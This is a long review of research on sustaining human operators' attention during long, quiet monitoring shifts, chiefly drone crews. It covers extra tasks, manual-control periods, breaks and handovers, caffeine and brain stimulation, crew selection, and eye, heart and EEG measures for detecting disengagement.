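*Vigilance Decrements in a Sustained Attention Task* (French, Carretta and Flach, 2011), a US Air Force Research Laboratory study, compared monitoring with and without interruptions. Sixteen civilian and military employees watched simulated video from two street cameras for 45 minutes, looking for 11 kinds of suspicious behaviour among ordinary street life. A target appeared about every two and a half minutes and typically stayed in view for 11 seconds. Each person did one session without interruptions and another in which either an alarm or a thinking task interrupted them at partly random times.

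Neither kind of interruption significantly changed the number of targets people found. Detection fell in the second quarter-hour and partly recovered in the third. But only eight people tried each kind of interruption, and each quarter-hour contained about six targets. Missing one target lowered a person's score for that period by about 17 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect a moderate benefit.

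A second test, reported in *Combating Vigilance Decrements in a Sustained Attention Task* (Carretta and French, 2012), also found no benefit. Its schedule resembled the sensor-triggered one but did not depend on whether the person was paying attention. Carretta and French concluded that the failure to reproduce the earlier benefit cast doubt on the method's usefulness for real work, especially without physiological triggers.

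If scheduled tasks do nothing, then the 17% improvement in the 2009 experiment was probably a real benefit over having no task. But the Air Force also changed the watching task. The truck symbol in the earlier laboratory test was visible for 0.4 seconds, while the Air Force's suspicious behaviours lasted much longer and looked more like everyday activity. French and colleagues say they can't tell whether their different result came from the timing, the task or both.

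Workload seems to depend heavily on what people are asked to watch. The same people rated the workload of a 12-minute laboratory test with flashing letters at 62.5 out of 100, but rated watching the street video without interruptions at only 34. The video test was closer to a sensor operator's job, so evidence that letters and symbols overload people may not apply to a drone crew.

### Why an unrelated question may work better

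In *Boring but Demanding*, a driving experiment, Mishler and Chen found that an unrelated extra task worked better than a related one, although a related task seems more sensible because it keeps people looking in the right place. They had 117 people watch a 45-minute video from a partially automated car and respond whenever an oncoming vehicle crossed the centre line. One group occasionally answered general-knowledge questions, another answered questions about the road, and a third had no extra task.

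Detection declined and responses slowed over the drive. The decrement was smaller in the group asked general-knowledge questions than in the other two groups. The road questions did not give the same protection, although people had to look around the scene to answer them.

Simple versions of the two main theories don't explain this result. If people were only understimulated, both kinds of question should have helped, the road questions perhaps more, and if they were only overloaded, both should have done harm. Mishler and Chen concluded that both explanations were partly right. The general-knowledge questions may have relieved the monotony while leaving people's eyes free, whereas the road questions relied on vision, which people also needed to watch for hazards.

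A related task can still help if it directs attention to the right objects. Mishler and Chen cite a 2012 air traffic control experiment by Pop and colleagues in which having people click on each aircraft as it entered the airspace removed the decrement. Clicking on an aircraft makes the controller look at something that may later become a problem, whereas a question about a road sign draws attention away from the oncoming cars. Parsons and colleagues' drone volunteers likewise showed no decrement when they could destroy the threats they found, an extra action aimed directly at the target.

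For a crew watching a house, logging everyone who approaches the door is therefore more promising than counting the trees in the garden. The log would also help the next crew. But typing it could take the operator's eyes off the door, so a spoken note would be safer.

In Mishler and Chen's review, the tasks that helped were mostly occasional and didn't overlap with the main task. For example, a short voice exchange every 15 minutes improved truck drivers' performance in a simulator. The harmful tasks tended to be continuous, relied on working memory and had to be done at the same time as the main task. A meta-analysis they cite found that drivers using mobile phones were worse at detecting hazards and had more collisions.

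*Brief and rare mental "breaks" keep you focused* proposes that occasional tasks help because the brain gradually stops treating an unchanging goal as active, and briefly switching to another task renews it. Performance declined steeply among people who held digits in memory until the end of a visual watch, while those who switched to recalling digits during the watch avoided the decline. However, Helton and Russell's students, who stopped watching ovals to look for letters, became about as inaccurate as those who never stopped. The letters may have been too similar to the ovals to count as a mental break.

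Spoken questions also might not suit drone crews as well as they suited the drivers. Crews already listen to the radio and exchange messages with troops and analysts. A quiz question asked during a radio call would compete with the call for the crew's hearing and working memory.

### Ten minutes of manual control

Engineers could give operators back some of the work that automation took away, instead of inventing a task for them. *Adaptive automation* does more or less depending on the situation or the operator's state. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* argues that it should do less when things become quiet, so that the operator's workload stays within a suitable range.

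Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether temporarily giving operators more to do keeps them alert. Participants did three 30-minute sessions in a flight simulator. They kept the aircraft on track and managed the fuel by hand while automation handled the engine, and had to notice when the automation failed.

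During the first 40 minutes under automation, every group was poor at detecting the failures. In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. In another group, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard did. A comparison group left the task automated throughout. After the engine task returned to automation, both groups that had included a manual period detected significantly more failures than before.

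This is the best evidence for handing work back to operators, and it suggests that the system need not interrupt people who are already monitoring well. But the participants were busy with two other tasks the whole time and still missed most of what they were supposed to notice about the engine. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, likewise write that operators can monitor automation poorly when they have other tasks to do.

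Busyness therefore can't explain the benefit. More likely, handling the engine for ten minutes reminded people what normal readings looked like, or showed them that the automation was not doing everything correctly. If so, it matters which function operators take over. Steering a Reaper by hand for ten minutes might help a pilot notice a fault in the autopilot, but there is little reason to expect it to help with falling oil pressure, because the pilot would need to work with the engine readings for that.

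The benefit also may not last through a shift. The manual period came about halfway through 90 minutes of work, so its effect could be observed for at most about 40 minutes. A crew on an eight-hour shift might need several manual periods, and nobody knows whether later ones would work as well as the first.

*Sustaining attention under monitoring conditions* describes another laboratory task, in which people prevented moving dots from hitting an obstacle. Their performance held steady when they deflected half of the dots by hand, but dropped sharply when automation left them only 6%. The decrement also became smaller as targets became more frequent, so the people with more manual work may have stayed alert because they expected to act at any moment.

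Real engine failures are rare, but engineers could add simulated ones, much as airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. The drone's software could show a false engine reading and reveal the test as soon as the pilot responds. From then on, the pilot would have to be unable to mistake it for a real emergency. Inserting a fake person at the door of a real house in the drone's video would be much more dangerous, because the crew might report or pursue someone who does not exist, or dismiss a real person as a test.

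Manual work also suffers when something else needs attention. *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026) compared a joystick with a more automated system in which the operator's gaze helped direct a robotic arm. Participants also listened for signals, and routine listening slowed the joystick task by 12.1% on average and the more automated task by 1.7%. The researchers found no difference between the two systems in how accurately or quickly participants responded to the signals.

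In a second listening condition, the slowing was 2.7% with the joystick and 1.2% with gaze control, so the size of the difference varies. The experiment measured interference and did not test whether joystick users would be more alert after hours of quiet. But it shows why the pilot's hands-on period should come when a small delay or error won't matter. Changing to manual control can also create an emergency, as in the 2016 Nevada crash, where the pilot disabled stall protection while turning off the autopilot.

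### More aircraft for each crew

Commanders have another reason to want more vehicles per crew, because a limited number of people could then operate more drones. But more vehicles don't necessarily give operators enough to do. In the MIT simulation, each student supervised four drones, yet the required tasks took only 2.1% of the time, or about half a per cent per drone. If the work grew in proportion to the number of drones, it would take about 28 of them to fill the 14.6% of the session in which students chose to be active.

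Two drones are more likely to need help at once when an operator monitors 28 than when they monitor four. Suppose each drone needs attention 0.5% of the time, independently of the others. When one has an emergency, the chance that at least one other needs attention is about 1.6% with four drones and 13% with 28. The true risk could be much higher because problems are often connected, as when a storm or a lost satellite link affects several aircraft.

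Adding video feeds also doesn't necessarily give operators more useful work. French and colleagues' participants watched two camera feeds, but still found fewer targets after the first 15 minutes. In the simulation by Devlin, Moacdieh and colleagues, students found a much smaller share of targets when many feeds were active than when few were. Watching a second house might make the shift more interesting, but an operator looking at one house would miss a door opening at the other.

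Giving a crew extra aircraft seems most suitable when the software can alert the crew to the aircraft that needs attention and keep the problem from getting worse until someone responds. A drone travelling between two bases may meet both conditions, but one watching for a person who appears for ten seconds may meet neither.

### What Gao's model predicts

Most of these experiments lasted less than two hours, so researchers have to use a model to estimate what might happen during a longer watch. In Gao's computer model, low task load gradually reduces attention, which worsens the operator's response to an event. Extra work should therefore help if it slows this decline, but the operator also has to be free to respond when the event comes.

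A much simpler model, with invented numbers, shows why the length of the watch matters. Suppose attention moves towards a resting level and covers half of the remaining distance every hour. Then

attention after t hours = L + (S − L) × ½ᵗ,

where S is the starting level and L is the resting level. Attention here means the share of available time that an operator spends attending to the mission. It starts at 90% and, without extra work, falls towards 30%. It would be 60% after one hour and about 34% after four.

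Now suppose an unrelated task raises the resting level to 60% but takes up a fifth of the operator's time. The mission then gets only four-fifths of the attention that the formula predicts, which is 72% at the start, 60% after one hour and about 50% after four. The extra task therefore reduces attention to the mission during the first hour and increases it afterwards. With these numbers, the task would look harmful in a half-hour experiment but useful in a four-hour one.

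The timing would change if attention fell faster or if the task took more time. If the task occupied half of the operator's time, attention to the mission would be about 31% after four hours, slightly lower than with no extra task. The same would happen more quickly if operators found the task so interesting that they kept thinking about it afterwards.

Gao did not test the model by adding work at different times in a long watch, so any claim about whether, or how much, extra work reverses the decline is still an inference. A good test would give similar crews the same short task in the first, third or fifth hour and then present every crew with an identical emergency.

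### Phones, books and games

People with little to do often find their own extra tasks. A squadron might ban phones to keep its crews watching, or permit them in the hope that an occasional distraction will keep crews awake.

The reactor experiment supports the ban most directly, though the evidence is only moderate. Volunteers without phones, books or the internet cleared the alarm more often than those who had them. Hart found that more attentive drone operators tended to score higher, which also supports the ban.

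In 2009, the pilots of Northwest flight 188 flew about 150 miles past Minneapolis, their destination. They told investigators that they had been using their laptops to discuss work schedules, which shows how absorbing an outside task can become. Mkrtchyan and colleagues cite the case as an example of automation contributing to low vigilance. Removing the laptops might have prevented the mistake, though two bored pilots could also have become absorbed in a conversation.

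One argument for letting crew members use phones or read is that people without a phone still get distracted. In the reactor experiment, they often looked around the laboratory instead. Another is that these activities may help prevent drowsiness. Mishler and Chen cite a 2015 study by Miller and colleagues in which people who read or watched videos in an automated car were less likely to become drowsy than those who only supervised it. Reading may cause a crew member to miss a brief event, but a crew member who falls asleep will miss it too.

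However, Miller's participants had 20 seconds' notice before they had to take control, which is enough time to put down a book and look at the road. A sensor operator who has to notice that a man is already leaving a house gets no such warning.

*When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) tested how people took over a partially automated car in a simulator while they were having a conversation, doing a memory task or doing nothing else. Whether the hazard was a pedestrian or a crash affected their driving more than the extra task did. This suggests that talking doesn't necessarily ruin a takeover. Neither task required looking at a screen, so the result doesn't show that phones are harmless. The paper also cites earlier research in which visual tasks such as reading led to fewer glances at the road than listening tasks did, and to slower, less stable takeovers.

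A rule that treats all distractions alike therefore makes little sense. Music or conversation leaves the eyes free, although it can mask a quiet radio call. A book takes the eyes away but is easy to put down. A fast video game occupies both eyes and hands, and players have a reason to finish the level before they respond. If designers want to use a game to keep crews alert, they should make it pause instantly, without a penalty, and put any warning where the player is already looking.

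The fairest test would compare crews banned from using their phones, crews free to use them, and crews in which one member may look away for short periods while another watches. The third rule seems the most promising for a Reaper crew because it would give each person some relief without leaving the screen unattended. It would work only if both members can recognise the event they are watching for and agree aloud on who is watching.

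### When added work is worth the interruption

The benefit between interruptions has to outweigh the harm during them. If b is the share of the watch that the extra task takes up, then

overall miss rate = b × (miss rate during the task) + (1 − b) × (miss rate the rest of the time).

Suppose an operator misses 30% of brief events when there is no extra task. With an extra task, the operator misses 60% while doing it and 20% the rest of the time. A task that takes two minutes out of every 20 lowers the overall miss rate to 24%. One that takes up a quarter of the watch leaves the rate at 30%, and one that takes up half raises it to 40%.

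Extra work is most likely to help someone whose attention has already declined. Mkrtchyan's students were distracted so little that a chime could hardly improve their attention, whereas St. John and Risser got better results by waiting for signs of inattention before intervening. Without reliable sensors to detect inattention, a supervisor could at least leave an attentive crew alone early in the shift and save any extra task for later.

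An added task should be short and stop as soon as something happens. It should also use different abilities from monitoring, unless it directs attention to what might go wrong. A spoken question every 20 minutes fits these conditions better than a continuous memory test, and managing the engine readings for ten minutes has a clearer purpose than busywork.

The pilot and the sensor operator may need different rules about second tasks. A pilot waiting for a fault that triggers an alarm can take on a brief task, because the alarm will still be there when the pilot breaks off. A sensor operator watching for someone who may be visible for only ten seconds should not have a second task that requires looking away unless somebody else is watching.

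## Do breaks, crew changes, stimulants or selection help?

A sensor operator who can't safely take on a second task can still drink coffee or take a ten-minute break while a colleague watches the screen. A squadron can also try to select people who cope well with long waits. None of these makes the watch less dull. The evidence is strongest for rest, but a drone crew member can rest only if somebody else takes over, and the replacement knows less about the mission. Caffeine helps people who are short of sleep. The evidence for brain stimulation and personality tests is much weaker.

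### How much a break restores

Mackworth's observers recovered fully after half an hour off, and Helton and Russell's students improved after two minutes. *Cross-Modal Conflict Increases With Time-on-Task in a Temporal Discrimination Task* cites earlier studies in which about ten minutes was enough. Its own participants' motivation to continue was still low after a 12-minute break (median 3, with answers from 1 to 7). Operators may therefore still lack motivation after a break long enough to restore their performance.

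Breaks sometimes don't help. In *Face matching in a long task*, people judged whether two faces belonged to the same person. They started at just over 80% correct, but by the 25th block they recognised only about half of the mismatched pairs as different people. Five-minute breaks made no measurable difference (p = 0.89). The researchers concluded that people had lost the ability to tell faces apart. But people were also answering "same" increasingly often, so a shift in their criterion could explain at least part of the decline. Rest may do little to change that habit, but telling people about their mistakes might correct it.

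It isn't clear that a change of task works as well as rest. In Helton and Russell's experiment, switching to letters did not restore accuracy. But *Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World* (Schumann, Steinborn and colleagues, 2022) cites a field study in which the type of break mattered less than having one. Waiting that demands vigilance doesn't count under its definition of rest, so a pilot who leans back but still has to listen for an alarm is not resting in that sense.

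It is unclear whether walking during a break helps more than sitting. Hemmerich and colleagues cite experiments in which light or moderate exercise helped people detect rare signals, but in *Combined and Isolated Effects of Acute Exercise and Brain Stimulation* exercise had no effect on Mackworth's clock test.

These experiments don't show how long recovery lasts during a shift. According to Schumann and colleagues, researchers typically use a test of 20 to 40 minutes with breaks of one to five minutes. A test that short can't show whether the tenth break of a night works as well as the first. Long breaks also have drawbacks, since people need time to get back into a task and often perform worse after a meal.

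Recommended limits on watches are much longer than the half hour in which a decrement can appear. Tvaryanas (2006), in *Human Factors Considerations in Migration of Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Operator Control*, cites advice to keep continuous vigilance work under four hours and suggests changing drone operators after six to ten. Shorter watches need more people:

people per seat = (length of watch + length of break) ÷ length of watch.

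A 10-minute break after every 30 minutes of monitoring requires four people for every three seats. Mackworth's schedule of alternating half hours on and off requires two people per seat, which would be hard for squadrons that are already short of crews.

### The first minutes after a handover

Drone crews transfer control in two main ways. In a changeover, a new operator takes over at the same control station. In a handoff, control passes to another station, often to a crew near the runway, who can land the aircraft more safely because they avoid the satellite link's delay of a second or more.

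A relief operator is fresher but has missed what happened earlier. In a 1959 air traffic control experiment by Kidd and Kinkade, which Tvaryanas reviews, performance was markedly worse for the first five minutes after a new controller took over. The loss was about half as large if the new controller had first worked in parallel with the outgoing one, or had watched and listened.

Tvaryanas also cites a study in which nearly half of controllers' errors came in their first 30 minutes on position. This may not mean that handovers cause errors. If controllers normally worked for an hour at a time, about half of their errors would fall in the first 30 minutes even if handovers did no harm. Predator mishaps involving operator error also clustered early in the duty period, but a crew that launches aircraft may do its most dangerous work then.

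The best length of watch depends on how quickly the newcomer catches up. Suppose an operator's miss rate rises steadily during a watch, and each handover adds some extra misses at the start. The length that minimises the average miss rate is

best length = √(2 × handover cost ÷ rate of decline).

The detection loss from a handover is the rise in the miss rate multiplied by how long it lasts. If, to use invented figures, a handover raises the miss rate by 30 percentage points for five minutes, and detection declines by ten points an hour during a watch, the best watch length is about 42 minutes. An overlap between operators that halves the handover loss shortens the best watch to 30 minutes, but if the newcomer needs half an hour to understand the scene, the best watch lengthens to 104 minutes. Real decrements often level off, which would favour longer watches. Army drone operators told researchers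 that they preferred long rotations because they understood the tactical situation better.

The accidents in the review suggest what a handover checklist should contain, although Tvaryanas does not provide one. Some happened because the receiving station had the wrong settings, and others because the new operator did not understand the state of the aircraft's systems. The crews should therefore compare settings before transferring control. The outgoing pilot should explain which automation is on, what it will do next and what has gone wrong so far. The sensor operator should say who is in the house, who has left and what the crew is waiting for.

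The incoming operator should watch for at least five minutes before taking over, and both operators should say aloud who has control. Replacing the pilot and the sensor operator at different times would keep one person in the station who remembers what happened earlier. One person also has to keep flying the aircraft during the handover. In the 2016 Nevada crash, the pilot worked through a handover checklist while the aircraft stalled.

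Even after a good briefing, the two crews work as a temporary team during a handover. Tvaryanas describes a drone simulation in which three-person teams needed four 40-minute missions to reach their best performance, far longer than a handover usually lasts. As of 2006, no study had tested drone handovers directly, so the five-minute figure comes from air traffic control. It may be too short for a crew following one person's movements all day.

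### Caffeine and modafinil

Most of the recent trials of stimulants test people who have been awake too long. *Effects of modafinil and caffeine on night-time vigilance of air force crewmembers* (Wingelaar-Jagt, Bottenheft and colleagues, 2022) studied 32 volunteers from the Dutch air force who had been awake for about 17 hours. Each person took 300 mg of caffeine, 200 mg of modafinil (a prescription drug that promotes wakefulness) and a placebo, each on a separate day.

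Modafinil and caffeine both improved vigilance in sleep-deprived people, with the largest difference from placebo between 4 and 8 a.m., according to PsyPost's *Modafinil and caffeine improve vigilance of individuals deprived of sleep*. Reactions became faster about two hours after the dose, and modafinil worked better than caffeine between 6 and 8 a.m.

Caffeine is hard to time because studies differ on when its effect peaks and how long it lasts. *Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due to sleep deprivation* cites one estimate that caffeine works best two to four hours after a dose and lasts up to six hours, and another that it peaks after one hour and lasts eight. Both estimates put the peak at least an hour after the dose, so a crew member who waits until their eyes start to close may take it too late.

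*Acute caffeine supplementation as a nutrition-based strategy*, a meta-analysis of studies of sleep-deprived military personnel, supports moderate doses during long watches but warns that caffeine can't fully make up for lost sleep. It recommends adding short naps and task rotation. Most of the participants were men from special operations or similarly selected units, who may not respond like a typical drone crew.

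Caffeine may do less to counter the vigilance decrement itself. *Augmenting Visual Search Performance with Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation (tDCS)* (Nelson, McKinley and colleagues, 2015) describes a 2000 experiment in which people who drank caffeine detected more targets than those who did not, but still got worse as the task went on. A sleepy pilot on a night shift therefore has a good reason to drink coffee, but there is less evidence that it helps a pilot who is well rested and bored.

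### A weak current through the scalp

Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) passes a weak current, usually one or two milliamps, between electrodes on the head. The current is too weak to make brain cells fire, but it may make them more or less likely to fire. Researchers compare it with a sham treatment in which the current stops after about a minute.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's early results were encouraging. In *Enhancing vigilance in operators with prefrontal cortex transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS)* (2014), 19 people detected more targets in a vigilance task with real stimulation than with sham stimulation. In *A comparison of the effects of transcranial direct current stimulation and caffeine* (2014), 30 people stayed awake for 30 hours and received stimulation, caffeine or a sham, in groups of ten. Half an hour of stimulation prevented a vigilance decrement.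 According to an Oxford Martin School article, the stimulated group scored about 60% on the vigilance test at 8 a.m., compared with 30% for the other two groups.

Nelson and colleagues then tested the method on a search task. Service members looked for a red circle among 80 blue circles and 80 red squares for 30 minutes. Eleven people finished the experiment, although the statistical tables list 12. Each received the sham on one day, anodal stimulation (positive electrode over the target area) on another and cathodal stimulation (negative electrode over the same area) on a third.

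| Accuracy | First 10 minutes | Second 10 minutes | Last 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sham | 83.9% | 78.0% | 77.4% |
| Anodal | 79.9% | 87.0% | 80.1% |
| Cathodal | 82.4% | 82.7% | 80.1% |

The overall effect of stimulation was not significant (p = 0.40), although the paper's abstract says that both kinds significantly improved accuracy. Of nine comparisons between treatments, only anodal against sham in the second ten minutes was significant (p = 0.016). That result would not remain significant after a standard correction for nine tests, and the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from two to 16 percentage points. Nelson and colleagues also stress that accuracy fell only with the sham, but people began the sham session four points higher than the anodal one, so they had further to fall.

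Other laboratories have often found no benefit from stimulation. *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation Does Not Counteract Cognitive Fatigue, but Induces Sleepiness* did not reproduce the earlier benefits, though it used a continuously demanding task instead of a monotonous one. The experiment with exercise and Mackworth's clock also tested stimulation and found no effect. Hemmerich and colleagues list five null results and some positive ones for the left frontal area alone.

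*HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands* (Hemmerich, Lupiáñez and Martín-Arévalo, 2024) reports the results that matter most for drone crews. It compared 120 people doing two easier versions of a vigilance task with 120 from earlier studies who had done the hardest version. Brain stimulation reduced the decrement only in the hardest version. The groups may also have differed in other ways, because the hardest-version data came from separate studies. Still, the work of a crew circling a quiet house seems closer to the easier versions, where stimulation did not help.

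Better settings may not solve the problem. Santander, Leslie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards optimized methodological parameters for maximizing the behavioral effects*, compared 93 results from 15 vigilance studies and found that the strength, duration and position of the current did not predict the benefit. Using more electrodes weakly predicted a greater benefit, but two unusual studies may account for that.

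Electrical stimulation might help operators more during an emergency than during the wait before it. Feltman and Kelley (2024) concluded in *Transcranial direct current stimulation and aviator performance during simulated flight* that this type of stimulation may help people respond to an unexpected in-flight emergency, though they found no differences on their secondary measures. Stimulating the vagus nerve through the neck has a similarly mixed record. An early study found benefits during sleep loss, but *Effects of cervical transcutaneous Vagus Nerve Stimulation (ctVNS) on military cognitive performance*, which used a different protocol, found none on any of three cognitive tasks.

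### Choosing people for the wait or the emergency

*Boredom at Work* (Kerce, 1985), a US Navy literature review on staffing monotonous jobs, was prompted by the problem of guarding nuclear weapons. It describes a dilemma that also applies to drone crews. The job needs little skill on most days, but an emergency demands training and fast decisions, and the people best able to handle an emergency are probably the most likely to be bored on ordinary days.

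The dilemma may be less serious than it looks. In one Army experiment, more intelligent soldiers found a dull task more boring (r = 0.33). In a study of long-distance truck drivers, the more intellectual ones were also somewhat more bored, but they performed no worse. Kerce proposed that well-qualified people get bored more easily but are less likely to let it affect their work. If so, a squadron should choose people who can handle an emergency and treat boredom as a reason they might quit. But truck drivers have to steer constantly, so the result may not apply to watching a door.

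Tests of boredom proneness have not been very useful. Kerce judged them worse predictors of boredom at work than the job itself. In a survey of 23 occupations, the job accounted for 42% of the variation in boredom. Among the Predator crews at Nellis, boredom proneness did not correlate significantly with reaction time. With 28 people, only a correlation above about 0.37 would have been significant, so a weak link is still possible.

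Using a questionnaire to screen out applicants who get bored could backfire by letting through people who are content at the screen but not watching it. Kerce cites evidence that frequent daydreamers tolerate monotony better, presumably because they are thinking about something else. Extroverts did not report more boredom than introverts in two studies of factory workers, but they had more lapses of attention in a laboratory task.

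Other traits look promising only in single small studies. Conscientiousness was common among the top performers in MIT's drone simulation, while agreeableness helped predict performance in its missile defence experiment. If either trait mattered much, it should have stood out in both. *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* suggests that a heart measurement taken before a watch may indicate how well someone will perform. That might help a commander choose who takes each watch, but it would need testing on working crews.

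Even a fairly good selection test would improve performance only modestly. If scores correlated 0.3 with monitoring performance and the Air Force accepted only the higher-scoring half of applicants, average performance would rise by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Rejecting the other half would make it harder to fill drone positions, which the Air Force already struggles to do.

Training is an alternative, but Kerce's ideas for it needed testing. One was to teach people to build variety into the job. Another was to select people who visualise easily and train them to spend quiet hours imagining emergencies. Imagining emergencies would suit a pilot waiting for an alarm better than a sensor operator watching a door. General vigilance exercises seem less promising, because Tvaryanas notes that experience makes people more efficient only at the tasks they have practised.

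Tvaryanas also suggests dividing the job. A specialist team would practise rare emergencies and take control of a damaged drone from a station with better diagnostic displays, so the regular crew could be people who are good at monitoring. But the specialists would take over in the middle of an emergency, knowing almost nothing about the flight. In the 2024 crash in Africa, the pilot had about 18 seconds to adjust the throttle, which is too little time to brief a specialist.

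## Can a system detect that its supervisor has disengaged?

A break, a handover or an extra task helps most when an operator's attention has started to slip, so detecting that moment would be useful. Existing sensors can detect when someone looks away from the screen or closes their eyes. They are much worse at detecting when someone facing the screen has stopped following the mission. In small drone experiments, some signals varied with how quickly people responded, but researchers have not yet shown that a detector works on new people throughout a long, quiet shift.

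### Two operators watching the same door

Two sensor operators in the fifth hour of watching a house may both be sitting still, with their eyes on the door and their hands off the controls, even though one would react at once if the door opened and the other is planning a holiday. Until it opens, the job requires no action that would reveal the difference.

Disengagement detectors are hard to build because researchers need examples of moments when people were disengaged, but have no independent way to identify them. Bodonhelyi, Curinier and colleagues (2026) write in *Automatic Mind Wandering Detection in Educational Settings* that no objective sign in behaviour or brain activity identifies mind wandering with certainty. Researchers therefore still rely on people's own reports.

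Other studies use substitutes, which can change what the detector measures. In *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction* (2025), people supervised a simulated remotely piloted aircraft at three rates of work, one meant to produce underload. The researchers calculated the "correct" workload values from a computer model of the tasks. An algorithm trained on those values may estimate only how busy the job is, which the mission software could already report, and not whether the operator is paying attention.

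Timing is another difficulty. *Dual-Stream Fusion of Eye-Tracking and ECG Signals for Fatigue Detection*, a 2026 study of air traffic controllers, explains that researchers often collect one fatigue rating for a whole task and apply it to every short segment of the task's data. A detector trained this way can recognise a tiring session, but not the minute in which someone stopped paying attention.

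### Console inputs

The operator's control inputs are the cheapest signal of disengagement to monitor because they require no extra equipment, but they usually change only after the operator has failed to do something. Long gaps between inputs are normal on a quiet mission, and frequent clicking doesn't prove attention, because a bored operator may click to pass the time.

Devices that check whether someone is awake have a similar weakness, because a sleepy person can still respond to them. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* tested 14 professional drivers in a simulator and another six on a closed railway line. Each drove for 15 minutes, did an hour of demanding memory exercises and then drove for another 15 minutes. In the simulator, average sleepiness rose from 3.2 to 5.5 on a nine-point scale, but the drivers missed about as many prompts from the dead man's handle,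 which checks that a driver is responsive, after the exercises as before (0.43 against 0.47 on average).

### Gaze and blinks

An eye tracker can show within a second that an operator has turned to a phone. It is less informative about an operator who keeps looking at the door in the video feed but may not be paying attention to it.

In *Operator Engagement During Prolonged Simulated UAV Operation*, Roy, Bovo and colleagues looked for subtler signs of disengagement during a quiet task. Five volunteers each monitored a simulated drone for two hours with their phones off. They had only ten alarms, seven of which required them to identify a target. All five said that their minds had wandered. They made fewer fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) when they responded more slowly to the target alarms (r = −0.57).

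That relationship may not hold for other tasks. *Combining EEG and eye-tracking for cognitive and physiological states monitoring*, a systematic review from January 2026, lists more fixations per second as a sign of the vigilance decrement. A detector tuned to Roy's volunteers could therefore flag the wrong people on other tasks.

Blinks and eyelid closure are better signs of sleepiness. A common measure, PERCLOS, is the share of time that a person's eyelids are at least 80% closed. *Eye-tracking analysis to assess the mental load of unmanned aerial system operators* (Russo, Cardoso Junior and Villani, 2025) describes an experiment with ten sleep-deprived volunteers in which the irregularity of eye movements tracked declining performance more closely than PERCLOS did. Both measures might identify a pilot who is falling asleep, but they may miss a well-rested pilot whose mind is wandering.

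Another experiment in the same review used eye measures and reaction times to estimate drone operators' workload every minute, with 78% accuracy. That could help a squadron avoid overloading people. On a quiet shift, however, even an attentive operator would be expected to have a low workload reading.

People also differ in their normal blink rate, pupil size and way of looking at a screen. *The state of the art in assessing mental fatigue in the cockpit*, another 2026 review, recommends calibrating eye trackers for each person. It also warns that glasses, glare and head movements can spoil the data, though lighting is steadier in a ground control station than in a cockpit.

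### Heart activity

The time between heartbeats varies slightly, and some kinds of variation increase as the body relaxes. After the memory exercises in the train study, this variability rose and breathing slowed, both in the simulator and on the track. These were the most consistent results, but none of the study's statistical tests was significant.

The study had no comparison group that skipped the exercises, so the drivers may have just settled down. They also responded faster to objects beside the track on the second drive, averaging 3.7 seconds in the simulator, down from 4.5. A detector based on heart activity would therefore have raised more alarms during the drive in which they performed better.

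Heart measurements can also lag. The researchers calculated variability over ten-minute windows centred on each heartbeat, so a live system using the same method would be at least five minutes behind. A shorter window would reduce the delay but make the measurement noisier.

In Roy's drone experiment, slower responses went with a lower ratio of slow to fast rhythms in heart-rate variability (r = −0.57), but only three people's heart and brain recordings were usable. The researchers had to exclude one volunteer's recordings because he had sung to keep himself alert. Singing alters breathing, which affects the heart's rhythm, and talking on the radio can do the same.

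The link may also be a coincidence. Roy and colleagues compared response times with 14 measures of the eyes, heart and brain, and found two significant correlations. If the measures were independent, chance alone would produce at least two significant correlations about 15% of the time.

### Electrical activity in the brain

EEG could give the earliest warning, because brain activity may change before a person misses anything. To test this, Senoussi, Verdiere and colleagues (2017) compared EEG recorded just before events in a drone monitoring task with how quickly people then responded (*Pre-stimulus antero-posterior EEG connectivity predicts performance in a UAV monitoring task*).

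They measured coherence, which is how consistently two signals stay in step at a given frequency. They compared electrodes over the visual areas at the back of the head with electrodes at the front. Higher coherence at six cycles a second was associated with faster responses, and higher coherence at eight with slower ones.

The timing is encouraging because a system could in principle act on the signal before the operator has to respond. But a correlation across many responses doesn't show that the signal could predict whether the next one will be slow. The two frequencies are also close together, and people's brain rhythms differ, so a fixed boundary between "good" and "bad" coherence might suit one operator and misclassify another.

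*EEG-based performance estimation during a realistic drone piloting task* tested whether EEG could identify when lapses were more likely. Twenty-five people controlled a simulated drone for two hours, and the EEG identified periods with a higher risk of missed instructions with 62% accuracy. This was better than chance but far too low to justify replacing an operator. The participants also switched constantly between navigating and searching for targets, so they had much more to do than a crew watching a house.

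More precise brain measurements may detect disengagement better. In *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, Karimi-Rouzbahani recorded the brain's magnetic fields while people watched moving objects for rare collisions. When targets were rarer, the recordings contained less information about how close the objects were to colliding. The recordings also helped predict whether a person would miss a target. Such recordings come closer to measuring whether someone is following the scene than general signs of sleepiness do, but they normally require a scanner in a shielded room.

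With ordinary EEG, the same reading can have opposite meanings. According to the 2026 review of EEG and eye tracking, theta activity increases with fatigue and drowsiness, but also with mental workload. Alpha activity increases with fatigue, mind wandering and stress. *Cognitive fatigue assessment in operational settings* (Jahanpour, Berberian and colleagues, 2020) adds that researchers use many of the same EEG measures for mental fatigue and sleepiness, and that boredom's effects can be confused with fatigue. The Army study's theta results contradicted earlier research, and the train drivers' EEG did not change as the researchers had predicted.

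### Blood flow in the brain

The near-infrared method from Boyer's missile defence experiment detects changes in blood oxygen, which follow brain activity by a few seconds. That delay would still be short enough for many purposes. Head movements and blood flow in the scalp can distort the readings.

*Detecting Pilot's Engagement Using fNIRS Connectivity Features* (Verdière, Roy and Dehais, 2018) examines whether those features can distinguish pilots' engagement during automated and manual landings. Because pilots do different things in each kind of landing, a detector could tell the two apart from brain activity related to moving the controls, yet fail to separate an attentive pilot from an inattentive one during the same automated landing.

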